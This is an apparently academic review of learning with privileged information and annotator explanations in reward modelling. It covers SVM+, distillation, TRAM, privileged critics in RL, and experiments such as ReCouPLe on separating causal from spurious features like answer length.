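Annotators cannot supply slack values, so SVM+ estimates them as a function of the privileged information. Suppose an annotator prefers response B and adds, "A was clearer, but its link was dead." A model that sees only the text cannot detect the dead link. The note shows that the best text-based rule would get this pair wrong, so the learner need not distort its decision boundary to fit it.

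But the learner must now also learn a second function, which predicts the slacks. The error in that function normally shrinks like 1/√n, which would cancel the benefit unless the teacher's comments make the slacks unusually easy to predict. Vapnik and Izmailov conjecture that a good enough teacher can provide such comments. The hundredfold saving has been proven only for oracles, not for human annotators.

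### Distillation and the two-headed network

Neural networks do not have slack variables, so later methods transfer the information in other ways. One might train a network to predict the reason and then use the predicted reason as an extra input. *Unifying distillation and privileged information* advises against this because predicting an oncologist's report from a biopsy image is probably harder than deciding whether the image shows cancer. Its alternative, generalized distillation, has three steps:

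1. Train a teacher f_t to predict the labels y_i from the privileged descriptions x*_i.
2. Turn the teacher's outputs into soft labels, s_i = σ(f_t(x*_i) / T). The temperature T controls how far they move towards an even split.
3. Train a student f_s on the ordinary inputs x_i, with the loss (1 − λ) ℓ(y_i, σ(f_s(x_i))) + λ ℓ(s_i, σ(f_s(x_i))), where ℓ is the cross-entropy and λ sets how much the student imitates the teacher.

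If the teacher gives answer A in the wine-stain example a probability of 0.95 at T = 1, then T = 2 softens this to 0.81. With λ = 0.5, the student's training target is the average of the hard label 1 and the soft label 0.81, or about 0.91.

The mixed group of annotators shows how soft labels could save data. The best prediction was 0.65, and hard labels of 0 and 1 scatter around it with a variance of 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.23. A perfect teacher that reads the reasons would supply 0.95 for some comparisons and 0.2 for others. These also average 0.65, but with a variance of only 0.135. The student therefore needs about 40% fewer comparisons to estimate 0.65 equally well, and it is still estimating 0.65. (A temperature above 1 would shift the target, which is one way that distillation can change the endpoint by accident.)

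*Unifying distillation and privileged information* makes a stronger claim, about the rate itself. A student learning alone is assumed to approach the true function at a rate of 1/√n and the teacher at a rate of 1/n, thanks to its better representation. If the student learns from the teacher at a rate of 1/n^α, the total error is at most:

O((|F_s| + |F_t|) / n^α) + ε_l + ε_t

|F_s| and |F_t| are the capacities of the student's and teacher's function classes. The last two terms are approximation errors: ε_l for the student's class in matching the teacher, and ε_t for the teacher's class in matching the truth. Distillation helps if α exceeds 1/2, the teacher's class is small and the approximation errors are low. The argument for α > 1/2 is that a soft label contains more information than a hard one, which makes faster learning plausible without proving a faster rate. The same analysis concludes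 that a teacher helps most when data are scarce, just as the speed-up view would predict.

TRAM, the two-headed method in *Transfer and Marginalize*, avoids training a separate teacher. The privileged head and the ordinary head train on the same labels, but a stop-gradient prevents the ordinary head's errors from changing the layers they share, so only the privileged head shapes the features both heads use.

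TRAM's main purpose is to cope with bad labels. Suppose one annotator answers at random. A network trained without information about who supplied each label may change its features to fit the random ones. The privileged head can use the annotator's identity to fit those labels, so the features don't have to change.

*Transfer and Marginalize* reports a simulation with 2,500 examples in which 30% of the labels were random and the rest followed a sine curve. Features learned with the annotator's identity allowed a near-perfect fit to the average label, and features learned without it did substantially worse. In a classification version, predictions matched those of an ideal classifier 96.7% of the time using features learned with the identity and 91.0% using features learned without it.

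### Longer training, more data and a constant

In *Rethinking Knowledge Transfer in Learning Using Privileged Information*, Provodin, Katsimerou and colleagues (2024) reran the experiments behind both methods with different amounts of data, lengths of training and privileged information.

They began with two simulations from the original work on generalized distillation. Each example consists of 50 random numbers. In the "clean labels" simulation, a weighted sum of all 50 plus noise determines the label, and the privileged information is the sum without the noise. In the "relevant features" simulation, only three of the 50 numbers affect the label, and the privileged information is those three numbers, which is much like an annotator naming the features that decided a comparison.

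| Training examples | Clean labels: distilled | Clean labels: labels only | Relevant features: distilled | Relevant features: labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| 500 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| 1,000 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| 2,000 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| 5,000 | not reported | not reported | 0.97 | 0.97 |

These accuracies are the clearest support for the speed-up view. With clean labels as privileged information, training on 200 examples was about as accurate as training on 2,000 ordinary ones, but the advantage disappeared with more examples. Provodin and colleagues point out that such good privileged information is unlikely in practice, since it comes close to giving each example's exact distance from the boundary. The result is also limited because the 50 numbers vary independently, so a model can eventually learn from labels alone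 which three matter, whereas length and thoroughness don't vary independently in preference data.

Other reported gains did not even save data. In an experiment on handwritten digits, the teacher network received full images of 28 × 28 pixels and the student network received versions shrunk to 7 × 7. After 50 epochs, the student outperformed a network trained on labels alone, but the gap soon closed when all the networks kept training. The student also relied on a teacher that had been trained for 50 epochs, so the original comparison gave the student twice the total training.

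The original code for a robot-arm experiment mistakenly divided the soft labels by the temperature T instead of applying T inside the softmax, so a higher temperature pushed every target towards zero. When Provodin and colleagues replaced the teacher with one that always output zero, the student performed best.

A test of TRAM repeated the simulation with the random annotator but fed the privileged head a constant zero instead of the annotator's identity. The results were identical to those with the real identity. TRAM learned in fewer epochs than an ordinary network, but its extra layers must have caused the speedup, since the identity made no difference. After 200 epochs the ordinary network performed just as well at every sample size, so TRAM did not reduce the amount of data needed.

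Both networks also learned the same curve, 0.7 × sin(2πx), which is the mean of the labels. It peaks at 0.7 instead of the uncorrupted curve's 1 because the random labels average zero. TRAM's ordinary head still trains on every label, including the random ones, so it did not learn the uncorrupted curve despite the information about who supplied each label.

Finally, Provodin and colleagues tried four real datasets. In the first, the task was to predict whether a shopper would buy an item, and the privileged information was whether the shopper later clicked on it or put it in the cart. The scores below are percentage accuracies for the asteroid dataset and the smoking and drinking dataset. For the other two datasets, they are a ranking measure where chance scores 0 and a perfect ranking scores 100.

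| Task | Labels only | Distillation | TRAM | Teacher that keeps the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases | 63.13 | 62.88 | 62.89 | 73.23 |
| Heart disease | 61.64 | 61.11 | 61.62 | 67.38 |
| Hazardous asteroids | 90.28 | 90.29 | 90.26 | 91.35 |
| Smoking or drinking | 69.05 | 69.09 | 66.54 | 73.08 |

The teacher's scores show that the information helped a model that still had access to it, but the students gained almost none of that advantage. On the last task, TRAM did clearly worse than training on labels alone. The asteroid, heart and smoking datasets have roughly 90,000, 260,000 and 900,000 records, so a method that only reduces the amount of data needed could have helped little. The networks had two layers, and none of the privileged information was a reason stated in words. Provodin and colleagues write that their findings do not rule out a transfer of knowledge from privileged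 information, but the findings do show that a gain at one sample size and one training length is not evidence of such a transfer.

### When the transfer costs more than it saves

A linear example helps explain why distillation can fail even with useful information. Provodin and colleagues take labels of the form y = x · w + z · v + noise, where the learner wants w, the privileged inputs z are unrelated to x, and the noise has variance σ². For regression on x alone, the expected squared error in w is:

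d_x (σ² + |v|²) / (n − d_x − 1)

where d_x is the number of ordinary inputs and d_z, below, the number of privileged ones. If a teacher first fits the labels from both x and z, and a student then fits the teacher's predictions from x, the error is approximately:

d_x |v|² / (n − d_x − 1) + d_x σ² / (n − d_x − d_z − 1)

With 50 ordinary inputs, 10 privileged ones, 200 examples, and σ² and |v|² both equal to 1, the error is 0.67 for labels alone and 0.70 for distillation. A perfect teacher would have reduced the error to 0.34 by removing the noise, but this teacher had to learn from the same 200 noisy labels, and its own errors more than offset that reduction.

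The linear analysis in *Transfer and Marginalize* instead fits x and z together, keeps the resulting weights on x, and replaces z with its average at test time. In this example, that leaves an error of 0.36, nearly half the label-only error, using the same information. At 20,000 examples, all of these errors are below 0.01. Whether there is any benefit can depend on the method, but in this setting the benefit is temporary under every method.

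Sharoni and Sabato (2023), in *On the Capacity Limits of Privileged ERM*, identify a more general cost. Empirical risk minimization (ERM) means choosing the rule with the fewest training errors. The privileged version chooses two rules together, an ordinary rule h and a rule φ that reads the privileged information and flags examples to ignore:

minimise Σ max{1[h(x_i) ≠ y_i], φ(x*_i)}

Each example adds one to the total if h misclassifies it or φ discards it. Ideally, φ discards exactly the examples that no available h could get right, which leaves a cleaner problem. But φ also has to be learned, and the error guarantee can improve on that of ordinary ERM only if d* is at most about 2.25 times d, where d and d* are the VC dimensions of the sets from which h and φ are chosen. Sharoni and Sabato also refute an earlier claim that the capacity of the combined problem is d + d*. In their counterexample,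 both sets have dimension d, but the combined capacity is 3d.

Their sufficient condition for an improvement is even stricter. It requires d* to be no larger than d, and it never holds when an ordinary rule already fits every training example, because then there is nothing to ignore.

This result carries over only loosely to reward models, because a pretrained language model can read a rationale before reward training begins, and because the result is a worst-case guarantee for a single algorithm that counts errors as 0 or 1. Sharoni and Sabato suggest that with the smoother losses used in practice, privileged information might also make optimisation easier. If the result did carry over fully, it would favour short, structured reasons, since a choice from a list of eight features needs only a simple φ, whereas free text can differ in endless ways.

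Bokov and colleagues' theory does not depend on a particular algorithm. It uses PAC-Bayesian bounds, which limit the error of a weighted collection of rules by its training error plus a penalty for departing from weights fixed in advance. They define Z as the average of exp(−λ × training error) over those initial weights, where λ is now a constant that sets how heavily training errors count. Z* is the same quantity for rules that also use the privileged information. The information's potential is the gap ΔZ = log Z* − log Z, and training data alone is enough to estimate it.

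Suppose every rule under consideration has a training error of 0.3 without the reasons and 0.1 with them, and λ is 10. Then ΔZ = −1 − (−3) = 2. The guarantee for the deployed predictor is better than the label-only guarantee if ΔZ > λD, where D is the rise in training error once the reasons are removed. Here D must be below 0.2, so the predictor has to keep some of its advantage without the reasons. A positive ΔZ alone is not enough to guarantee an improvement at deployment.

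Their two experiments used very small samples. One estimated a mixture of two clusters from eight points, with each point's cluster as the privileged information. Across different amounts of cluster overlap, ΔZ had a correlation of 0.91 with the actual gain. The other used 50 points, with unreliable labels near a circular boundary and each point's distance from that boundary as the privileged information. The gain fell towards zero as the distances became noisier. The formal guarantees don't cover the losses used in either experiment, so ΔZ served only as a diagnostic. The experiments show that privileged information can help when examples are this scarce, which neither side disputes.

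### Reference answers for the critic

In reinforcement learning work from August 2026, privileged information leaves the optimum unchanged by design. The "critic" here is a network, not a written critique. It takes an unfinished answer and predicts the reward that answer will earn. Training then updates the policy in proportion to the advantage, which is the actual reward minus the prediction. If an answer earns 1, the update is small when the critic predicted 0.9 and large when it predicted 0.2. Because developers discard the critic after training, it can be given information that the policy lacks, such as the correct answer.

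Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026) explain in *LE CRITIQUE* why this doesn't bias the policy. The probabilities of all possible next tokens must sum to 1, so subtracting any quantity that doesn't depend on the next token leaves the average update unchanged. A reference answer doesn't depend on the next token, but a grader's verdict on the finished answer does, because the policy chose the tokens being graded. More accurate predictions make individual updates less noisy without changing the best policy.

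They trained a language model with 4 billion parameters in four settings, and the privileged critic gave the highest training reward in all of them. The largest gain was on Sudoku, where an ordinary critic must more or less solve the puzzle to judge whether a move is good. In another setting, a mixture of reasoning tasks with one answer per prompt, policies with ordinary and privileged critics improved at similar rates for much of training, but the one with the ordinary critic levelled off earlier. If the privileged critic only sped up learning, the other policy should eventually catch up. The runs may have been too short for that, or noisy updates may have left the policy stuck, but two runs per method are not enough to tell.

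Faster learning can also make overfitting start sooner. Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 1,460 mathematics problems and gave the reference answers only to the critic. Training reward rose faster than with an ordinary critic. Accuracy on problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition outside the training set, also rose faster at first, but it peaked earlier and then fell. At an early checkpoint, the critic with the answers would have looked better, while at a late one the ordinary critic might have. With about 40,300 problems, the reference answers led to faster training and better competition results. On a third task, with rubric-based rewards, giving the rubric to the critic improved its predictions but not the policy. All these experiments used rewards from fixed graders, and their results concern how a policy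 learns rather than which features a reward model uses.

Sometimes a model would learn nothing without help, because a policy that never succeeds at a task has no successes to reinforce. In *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) gave a model hints drawn from a stronger model's actions, and trained the same network to act both with and without them. In simulated shop support and travel planning, this beat the usual combination of imitation and reinforcement learning, even when that combination had access to the stronger model's full reasoning. The gains extended to airline support and to seven question-answering tasks with a search tool. Transfer became harder when the hints greatly changed the model's behaviour.

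Here privileged information clearly affected what the model could do after training, but it did so by changing which attempts the model could learn from. A reward model trained on a fixed set of comparisons makes no attempts of its own. Privileged information can also make the final model worse. *Balancing Capability Acquisition and Retention in Offline Agent Fine-Tuning* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which teachers with privileged information biased their students' solutions, suppressed self-correction or produced unstable gains. Venkatraman and colleagues note that self-distillation of this kind changes the optimal policy by adding the goal of matching a teacher, whereas a privileged critic leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

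### An endpoint for familiar inputs only

The weak premise is that the data distribution determines the best prediction, which is true only for inputs that can occur in that distribution. In the earlier example, one answer in every training pair was both more thorough and 100 words longer. If annotators choose that answer 88% of the time, a model that scores only thoroughness and a model that scores only length can both give the correct p(y|x). Their predictions differ only on pairs that never occur in the training data, such as two equally thorough answers of which one is padded. There is therefore no single model that label-only training must eventually reach.

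Provodin and colleagues' experiments could not have revealed such a difference. They drew the simulated test examples from the training distribution and split the real datasets by date, without deliberately breaking the link between any two features. Their results are evidence against a lasting gain in ordinary accuracy, but the other view doesn't predict one either.

*Unifying distillation and privileged information* does not rule out a change in reliance. It suggests that a teacher could build in robustness to shifts expected at test time, and compares a teacher to a good Bayesian prior, which adds knowledge about the boundary that the training sample lacks. Its experiments do not test whether a teacher can provide this robustness.

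In this argument, the model's target is the annotators' choices, but developers want to know which answer is better. If length sways some annotators, the best predictor of their choices will reward length, however many comparisons it trains on. If annotators gave honest reasons, developers might be able to identify those choices and correct or drop them. Training would then lead to a different endpoint because the labels had changed. TRAM's flattened sine curve is the result of leaving the labels unchanged.

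Reward models also usually stop training before they reach an endpoint. In the memorization study by Verhoeven and colleagues, held-out accuracy peaked after a single pass through the data. If a model learns to rely on length early and thoroughness late, an explanation that helps it learn thoroughness faster could change which feature dominates when training stops. Defenders of the speed-up view can answer that more comparisons would have the same effect, as long as some of them pair a short, thorough answer with a long, careless one.

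## Whether preference labels alone can separate the features

A two-feature model is enough to show how many comparisons it takes to separate a core feature from a spurious one using labels alone, and what happens when the two features always predict the same preference.

For each pair of answers, let c be +1 if answer A is more thorough and −1 if B is. Let s be +1 if A is longer and −1 if B is. The reward model computes the gap between the two scores as ac + bs and has to learn the weights a and b. The annotators care only about thoroughness, with true weights (2, 0), so they choose the more thorough answer with probability σ(2) = 0.88. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) analyses a larger model of the same kind, with many attributes that take the values +1 and −1 and a true reward that depends only on the causal ones.

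### When the features sometimes disagree

Suppose the longer answer is the less thorough one in a fraction q of the pairs. Pairs where the features agree reveal a + b, and pairs where they disagree reveal a − b. With unlimited data both come to 2, so the weights must be (2, 0), and nobody has to explain anything. With n comparisons, the typical error in b is about:

1 / √(0.105 × n × 4q(1 − q))

Here 0.105 is the variance of a single choice that goes one way 88% of the time. Getting the error down to 0.1 takes about 950 comparisons if the features disagree in half the pairs, 24,000 if they disagree in 1%, and 240,000 if they disagree in 0.1%. A model that starts with b fixed at 0 only has to estimate a, and 950 comparisons are enough however rare the disagreements are. So at 1% disagreement, the reason reduces the data needed by 96%, and the final weights are the same.

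The factor 4q(1 − q) equals 1 − α², where α is the correlation between c and s. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) uses the same quantity in linear regression to measure how much the spurious feature varies once the core feature is fixed. It proves that ordinary regression with enough data learns no reliance on the spurious feature on average. Ridge regularisation, a penalty on the size of all the weights, reintroduces that reliance. In the two-feature example, this penalty favours (1, 1) over (2, 0) because the squared weights sum to 2 rather than 4.

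They also prove that the penalty that gives the lowest ordinary test loss lies in a range where reliance is positive and still rising. A developer who tunes the penalty on ordinary held-out data will therefore unknowingly choose one that produces some reliance. The proof covers squared loss and normally distributed features, but experiments on coloured digits and small photographs showed the same pattern.

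Neural networks can also learn the intended feature from labels alone, though slowly. In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) trained two-layer networks on strings of +1s and −1s. A core function of the string determined the label, and a simpler, spurious function of other positions agreed with it at a set rate. Given unlimited fresh data, the networks eventually learned the core function perfectly, even at 99% agreement. This took longer when the spurious function was simpler or agreed more often with the core one, and training time rose sharply beyond a certain level of agreement. Neurons that had specialised in the spurious function stayed that way even after the network had learned the core one. Reward models usually stop training early, so they may never fully learn the intended feature.

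Even unlimited data do not always lead to (2, 0). Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, studied simple policies trained by direct preference optimization (DPO), which applies the Bradley-Terry loss directly to the policy and needs no separate reward model. They found that standard training can produce reliance on spurious features even with unlimited comparisons. A follow-up by Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), *Selective Tie Learning*, describes two ways this can happen. Spurious differences may predict the winner directly, or they may predict it through their correlation with core differences. Both depend only on the training distribution, so more comparisons from that distribution do not help.

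Both routes are open in the two-feature example, yet the labels recover (2, 0) because the annotators' choices follow exactly the formula that the model fits. A small departure from that formula can change the result. Suppose thoroughness differs by 1 in some pairs and by 3 in others, but annotators notice only which answer is more thorough, so that it wins 88% of the time in both groups. Suppose the more thorough answer is also longer by 1 in the first group and shorter by 1 in the second. Then only the weights (1, 1) fit every pair perfectly, because they give the same score difference of 2 in both groups (1 + 1 and 3 − 1). The model rewards length even though length didn't influence the annotators. A penalty on b would change the final weights but make the fit to the labels slightly worse. The speed-up view therefore requires both that the features sometimes disagree and that the model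 is flexible enough to describe how people choose.

### When they always agree

If s equals c in every pair, the labels determine only that a + b = 2. Gradient descent from (0, 0) changes both weights equally and stops at (1, 1), which is also the solution with the smallest sum of squares. On a swapped test, where the longer answer is always less thorough, the score gap is a − b = 0, so the model does no better than chance.

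Even a small penalty λb² moves the weights to (2, 0), as the gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues would. If training also includes ordinary weight decay, μ(a² + b²), which favours an even split, the two penalties together divide the total between a and b in the ratio (μ + λ) to μ. When λ equals μ, the weights are roughly (1.33, 0.67). *Masked IRL* (2025) uses a penalty of this general type for robots that learn from demonstrations. A language model identifies from the instruction which parts of the robot's state are irrelevant, and a "masking loss" trains the reward model to give the same score when those parts change.

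An auxiliary loss is less direct. Suppose that learning to predict the annotators' reasons makes the network represent thoroughness at twice its former scale, as 2c. With a new weight a′ on this larger feature, the score gap is 2a′c + bs, and the labels require 2a′ + b = 2. The solution with the smallest sum of squares is a′ = 0.8 and b = 0.4, which is equivalent to weights of (1.6, 0.4) on the original features. Tripling the scale would give (1.8, 0.2), so increasing the scale reduces reliance on length but does not eliminate it.

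Accuracy on swapped pairs would not show how much the model still relies on length. With weights of 1.6 on thoroughness and 0.4 on length, the more thorough answer in each swapped pair wins by 1.2, so the model ranks every pair correctly. Yet an answer that is five units longer still beats one that is one unit more thorough, by 2.0 to 1.6, and a policy can write very long answers. Even weights of 1.01 and 0.99 would give perfect accuracy on swapped pairs in this noiseless example. It is better to measure the spurious part of the score directly, as Moya and colleagues do by taking its average square, which they call "spurious energy". Here it equals b², so the auxiliary loss lowers it from 1 to 0.16.

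### When annotators do reward length

The penalty on b can make predictions worse if the claim that length doesn't matter is false. Suppose the annotators' true weights are 0.5 on thoroughness and 1.5 on length, and the features disagree in a fifth of the pairs. A model trained on enough labels predicts 85% of their choices correctly. Forcing b to 0 lowers this to 76%, because the model then scores the more thorough response higher in pairs where most annotators chose the longer one.

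Developers may want that if they regard the preference for length as a mistake. But if annotators really do prefer length and failed to mention it, the penalty trains the model against what they want. Because the features sometimes disagree in this example, the drop in accuracy at least gives developers a warning. If the features always agreed, the weights (2, 0) and (0.5, 1.5) would predict every choice equally well, and ordinary held-out comparisons could not reveal a wrong explanation.

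### Two ways to tell the views apart

Following the example, one could train models with and without reasons on increasing numbers of comparisons from one source and check whether the gap between them on swapped pairs closes. The gap should close if reasons only reduce the number of comparisons needed, and persist if the features never disagree in that source. But very rare disagreement is hard to distinguish from none. If the features disagree in 0.1% of comparisons, a dataset of 2,000 contains about two pairs that could separate them, so a gap that persists up to 2,000 comparisons is little evidence that it would persist at a million.

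The other check is to match the models on ordinary accuracy before comparing them on swapped pairs. Otherwise, the model trained with reasons may do better only because it is further along the same learning curve. Tien and colleagues showed that reward models can be accurate but misleading, so ordinary accuracy alone doesn't show which features a model relies on.

Both checks need more than one run per method. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) compared 25 reward models that had nearly the same accuracy on familiar data and found that they diverged on unfamiliar data, especially if they came from different pretraining runs. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) fine-tuned each of five pretrained language models 20 times, changing only the random seed, and the resulting models relied on particular shortcuts to very different degrees. Two models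 can therefore differ on a swapped test by luck. A control with uninformative reasons would also help, because Provodin and colleagues traced apparent gains from privileged information to other parts of the training set-up.

### Reasons where the features vary freely

*Pragmatic Feature Preferences* supports the speed-up view but cannot test the alternative. Its reward models are linear, like the one in the example, and learn from people's answers about which of two mushrooms they prefer and which size, colour or smell they prefer. The loss is (1 − β) times the Bradley-Terry loss on whole mushrooms plus β times the same loss on single features, with β = 0.5.

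People also say which features decided their choice. In the two-feature example, the winner is more thorough and longer, and swapping the unmentioned feature, length, adds a pair where the winner is more thorough but shorter. The weights must now satisfy a − b = 2 as well as a + b = 2, so they have to be (2, 0). Hase and Bansal point out that in simple models the same information can enter either as extra training targets or as a prior on the weights, and here the swapped pair has the same effect as a penalty on b. The swap assumes only that the unmentioned features don't matter for the values in this pair. Trying every possible value would require assuming that they never matter.

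In simulations, mushrooms had six features with three possible values each, and one, three or all six affected the reward. The combined method needed fewer comparisons than labels alone to learn an accurate reward. The difference was largest when only one feature mattered, as expected from the arithmetic above, because a learner that knows which five weights are zero has only one left to estimate. The pattern held for flight bookings with eight features, where GPT-4 extracted the relevant features from people's free-text descriptions.

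A study with 36 participants gave similar results. Those who described the relevant features did not find the task significantly harder or more frustrating than those who only made comparisons. However, participants answered according to a reward function they had been given, not their own tastes. They had learned to calculate each mushroom's score, so they knew exactly which features mattered. The comparisons were also drawn at random, so no feature systematically accompanied another. Labels alone would eventually have been enough to learn the right weights, and the study had no swapped test because there was no spurious link to reverse.

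### ReCouPLe and the coloured cubes

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, presented at a machine-learning conference in 2026, comes much closer to the case where the features always agree. Its method, ReCouPLe, trains an encoder that turns a robot's movement τ into a vector φ(τ). A frozen language model turns the task description into a vector θ and the stated reason into a vector ψ. The reward is the inner product φ(τ) · θ. ReCouPLe splits the movement's vector into a part that points along the reason and a part at right angles to it:

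φ∥ = (φ · ψ / |ψ|²) ψ, and φ⊥ = φ − φ∥

Multiplying each part by θ gives two rewards, r∥ and r⊥. The reason loss makes r∥ account for the choice, the ratio loss caps r∥'s share of the total reward, and a consistency loss limits r⊥. The equality version of the consistency loss adds (r⊥(A) − r⊥(B))², which pushes r⊥ to be the same for both movements. The inequality version only encourages the gap in r∥ to exceed the gap in r⊥, and adds a Bradley-Terry loss on the total reward.

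If r∥ contained only ac and r⊥ only bs, the equality version would be exactly the penalty b².

The main experiment used simulated scenes with two cubes of different sizes, one red and one blue. The robot had to handle the larger cube. In the "Pick" task the larger cube was always red in training, and in the "Place" task it was always blue. The test scenes swapped the colours. Each task had 1,000 comparisons, and the reason given was always "the cube is larger". The inputs listed each cube's colour, size and position in random order, so the model could not learn to pick whichever cube came first.

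| Training | Pick, ordinary | Pick, swapped | Place, ordinary | Place, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels, one task | 0.980 | 0.540 | 1.000 | 0.830 |
| Labels, both tasks | 0.953 | 0.600 | 1.000 | 0.820 |
| Both tasks, auxiliary reason loss | 0.940 | 0.620 | 1.000 | 0.800 |
| Both tasks, ReCouPLe (equality) | 0.993 | 0.820 | 1.000 | 0.940 |
| Both tasks, ReCouPLe (inequality) | 0.967 | 0.633 | 1.000 | 0.807 |

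The model trained on labels alone scored 0.540 on swapped pairs, which suggests it relied on a mixture of colour and size, since a model that used only colour would get nearly all of them wrong. The fair comparison for ReCouPLe is the model trained on labels from both tasks, which scored 0.600, because some of the rise from 0.540 came from adding the other task. The auxiliary loss, adapted from *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, trains φ · ψ to predict the choice but places no limit on the rest of the reward, and it hardly helped. The equality constraint raised accuracy on swapped pairs by 22 points on Pick and 12 on Place, while ordinary accuracy was nearly the same for every method. We would expect this result if explanations change what the model relies on.

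The ablations suggest that the constraint caused the improvement. Without the consistency loss, average swapped accuracy on the two tasks fell from 0.872 to 0.726, close to the 0.710 from training on labels from both tasks. Removing the ratio loss as well made no difference. The reason loss alone therefore improved accuracy very little, even though it forced r∥ to predict the choice, because the total reward could still depend on colour through r⊥.

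The equality version still reached 0.783 on swapped Pick pairs and 0.940 on Place when only a quarter of the pairs had reasons. Replacing the single phrase with 16 paraphrases did no harm either, although some, such as "red cube is larger", mentioned colour.

The team also varied the number of comparisons, which is the other check that the two-feature example suggests. These are the accuracies on swapped Pick pairs:

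| Comparisons per task | 200 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels, both tasks | 0.573 | 0.627 | 0.600 | 0.693 |
| Auxiliary reason loss | 0.540 | 0.613 | 0.620 | 0.760 |
| ReCouPLe (equality) | 0.733 | 0.820 | 0.820 | 0.913 |

ReCouPLe did better with 200 comparisons than labels alone did with 2,000, and its lead grew from 16 points to 22. On Place, the lead grew from 8 points to 15. On Pick, both of the other methods made their largest gains in the last step, from 1,000 to 2,000 comparisons, which doesn't really support the paper's conclusion that they quickly hit a ceiling. The evidence shows only that the gap did not close within the range tested, and each figure is an average of only three runs.

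With four tasks instead of two, the advantage was much smaller. The equality version beat labels alone by 7 points on Pick and 4 on Place, tied on a pushing task and lost by 5 on a pulling task. In the pushing task, a model trained on that task's labels alone scored 0.987 on swapped pairs, even though colour predicted size perfectly in training. The network evidently used size by default there, so there was no reliance on colour for an explanation to correct.

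Reward models relied more on colour when they were trained on camera images. With labels from one task, accuracy on swapped Pick pairs was 0.167, well below chance. With four tasks, it was 0.533 for labels alone, 0.807 for the auxiliary loss and 0.960 for ReCouPLe. So a plain auxiliary loss can sometimes produce a large shift, closer to the move to (1.6, 0.4) than to the negligible gain in the first experiment. Ordinary accuracy on Pick also differed more here, at 0.867 for labels and 0.980 for ReCouPLe, so part of the improvement may come from better learning in general.

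In another experiment, the background colour predicted which movement was better, and the reasons varied from pair to pair. After the colours were swapped, labels from both tasks gave accuracies of 0.367 and 0.227. The inequality version reached 0.793 and 0.900, this time beating the equality version. The team expects this when the choices have many different reasons, because the equality version wrongly penalises real differences that the stated reason leaves out. Answers from a language model usually differ in many ways at once, so the inequality version may be more relevant to them.

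The team also used the reward models to score recorded robot behaviour, then trained policies on the scored recordings. In colour-swapped scenes, policies trained on ReCouPLe's rewards succeeded more often than those trained on the other rewards, most clearly in picking and pulling. The advantage in pulling is odd because the four-task reward model was slightly less accurate on that task than the one trained on labels. Since these policies learned from a fixed set of recordings, they had little chance to exploit the reward in new ways.

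### What ReCouPLe's tasks leave open

The losses alone do not guarantee that r∥ measures size, because the encoder can place any feature along the direction for "the cube is larger". If the larger cube were red in every training pair, an encoder that put redness there would satisfy the reason loss, and nothing in r⊥ would need correcting. In the example, the penalty on b works only if the model has already identified which feature is s.

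This solution fails in the experiments because the colours differ between tasks. If the shared direction tracked redness, it would predict the choices in Pick but get them wrong in Place, whereas size predicts them in both. A model given only labels is trained on the same scenes, but it can learn to favour red when picking and blue when placing. The reason adds the information that both tasks share one criterion, and under a single criterion the pooled comparisons separate size from colour. The background experiment also reversed its colours between tasks.

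ReCouPLe's reasons therefore add information that the labels lack, but they do so by linking comparisons whose preferred options differ in colour. The experiments don't include a model trained with reasons on a single task, which would correspond directly to the case where s always equals c. In chatbot data, longer answers tend to win across most topics, so linking comparisons through the shared reason "more thorough" might not help in the same way.

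The reasons were also simulated. In the cube scenes, they were always true and named the only feature that mattered. In the background experiment, a program picked each reason at random, with higher odds for the parts of the true reward that had contributed most to the choice. This imitates a person who sometimes gives a secondary reason, but not one who says they chose by size when they actually chose by colour.

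### A case where naming the feature failed

The counting task in Hase and Bansal's 2021 paper gives the opposite result. Each input is a sequence of 20 integers, and the label depends on whether one integer appears more often than another, for example whether there are more 80s than 40s. The first integer, the "index", determines two candidate pairs of integers, and the second, the "indicator", determines which pair sets the label. That pair is the causal feature, and the other is the spurious feature. The two pairs are equally easy to count, so the network should not favour either.

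The network was RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, trained on 5,000 sequences. The explanations were part of its input in both training and testing, so they were not privileged information. A full explanation listed the index and both pairs, and a shorter one listed only the pair that determined the label. In some training sets the two pairs always gave the same answer, and in others they agreed only half the time, as they did in the test.

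Of the four combinations, only full explanations with pairs that agreed half the time succeeded, with accuracy above 99%. In the other three, accuracy stayed at about 75%, which is what a network gets by answering yes whenever either pair has the right order. Naming only the causal pair failed even when the labels could have been used to tell the two pairs apart. The network received this explanation as two more integers at the end of a list of integers. Hase and Bansal found the failure surprising and warn against assuming that a model interprets an explanation as people would.

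On the same task, explanations also reduced the amount of data needed. With labels alone, accuracy rose slowly, from about 62% with 5,000 sequences to 87% with 50,000. With full explanations, taken from other training examples with the same index, it exceeded 98% with only 5,000. However, the method brought no improvement on three real language datasets.

ReCouPLe fixes in advance how a reason affects the score, whereas RoBERTa had to learn from the labels how to use its explanations. It could not learn this when the two pairs always agreed, because counting either pair gave the right answer on every training example. The network could therefore ignore the indicator without increasing its loss. With a constraint on the score, the loss rises whenever the score depends on the wrong part of the representation.

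## Whether supervising a model's explanations changes what it relies on

ReCouPLe's losses act directly on the score. Most explanation supervision instead acts on an attribution map or a written reason, and training can improve either one while the score still depends on the same features. The most careful tests of this use classifiers rather than reward models, because researchers can add a shortcut to images or short texts, remove it and count the errors.

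### Plausible and faithful explanations

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes plausible explanations, which convince people, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect how the model reached its output. Suppose a reward model scores the two wine-stain answers by length alone. Highlighting the warning about the dryer would be a plausible but unfaithful explanation of answer A's score. A faithful explanation would be the word count, which no annotator would accept as a good reason.

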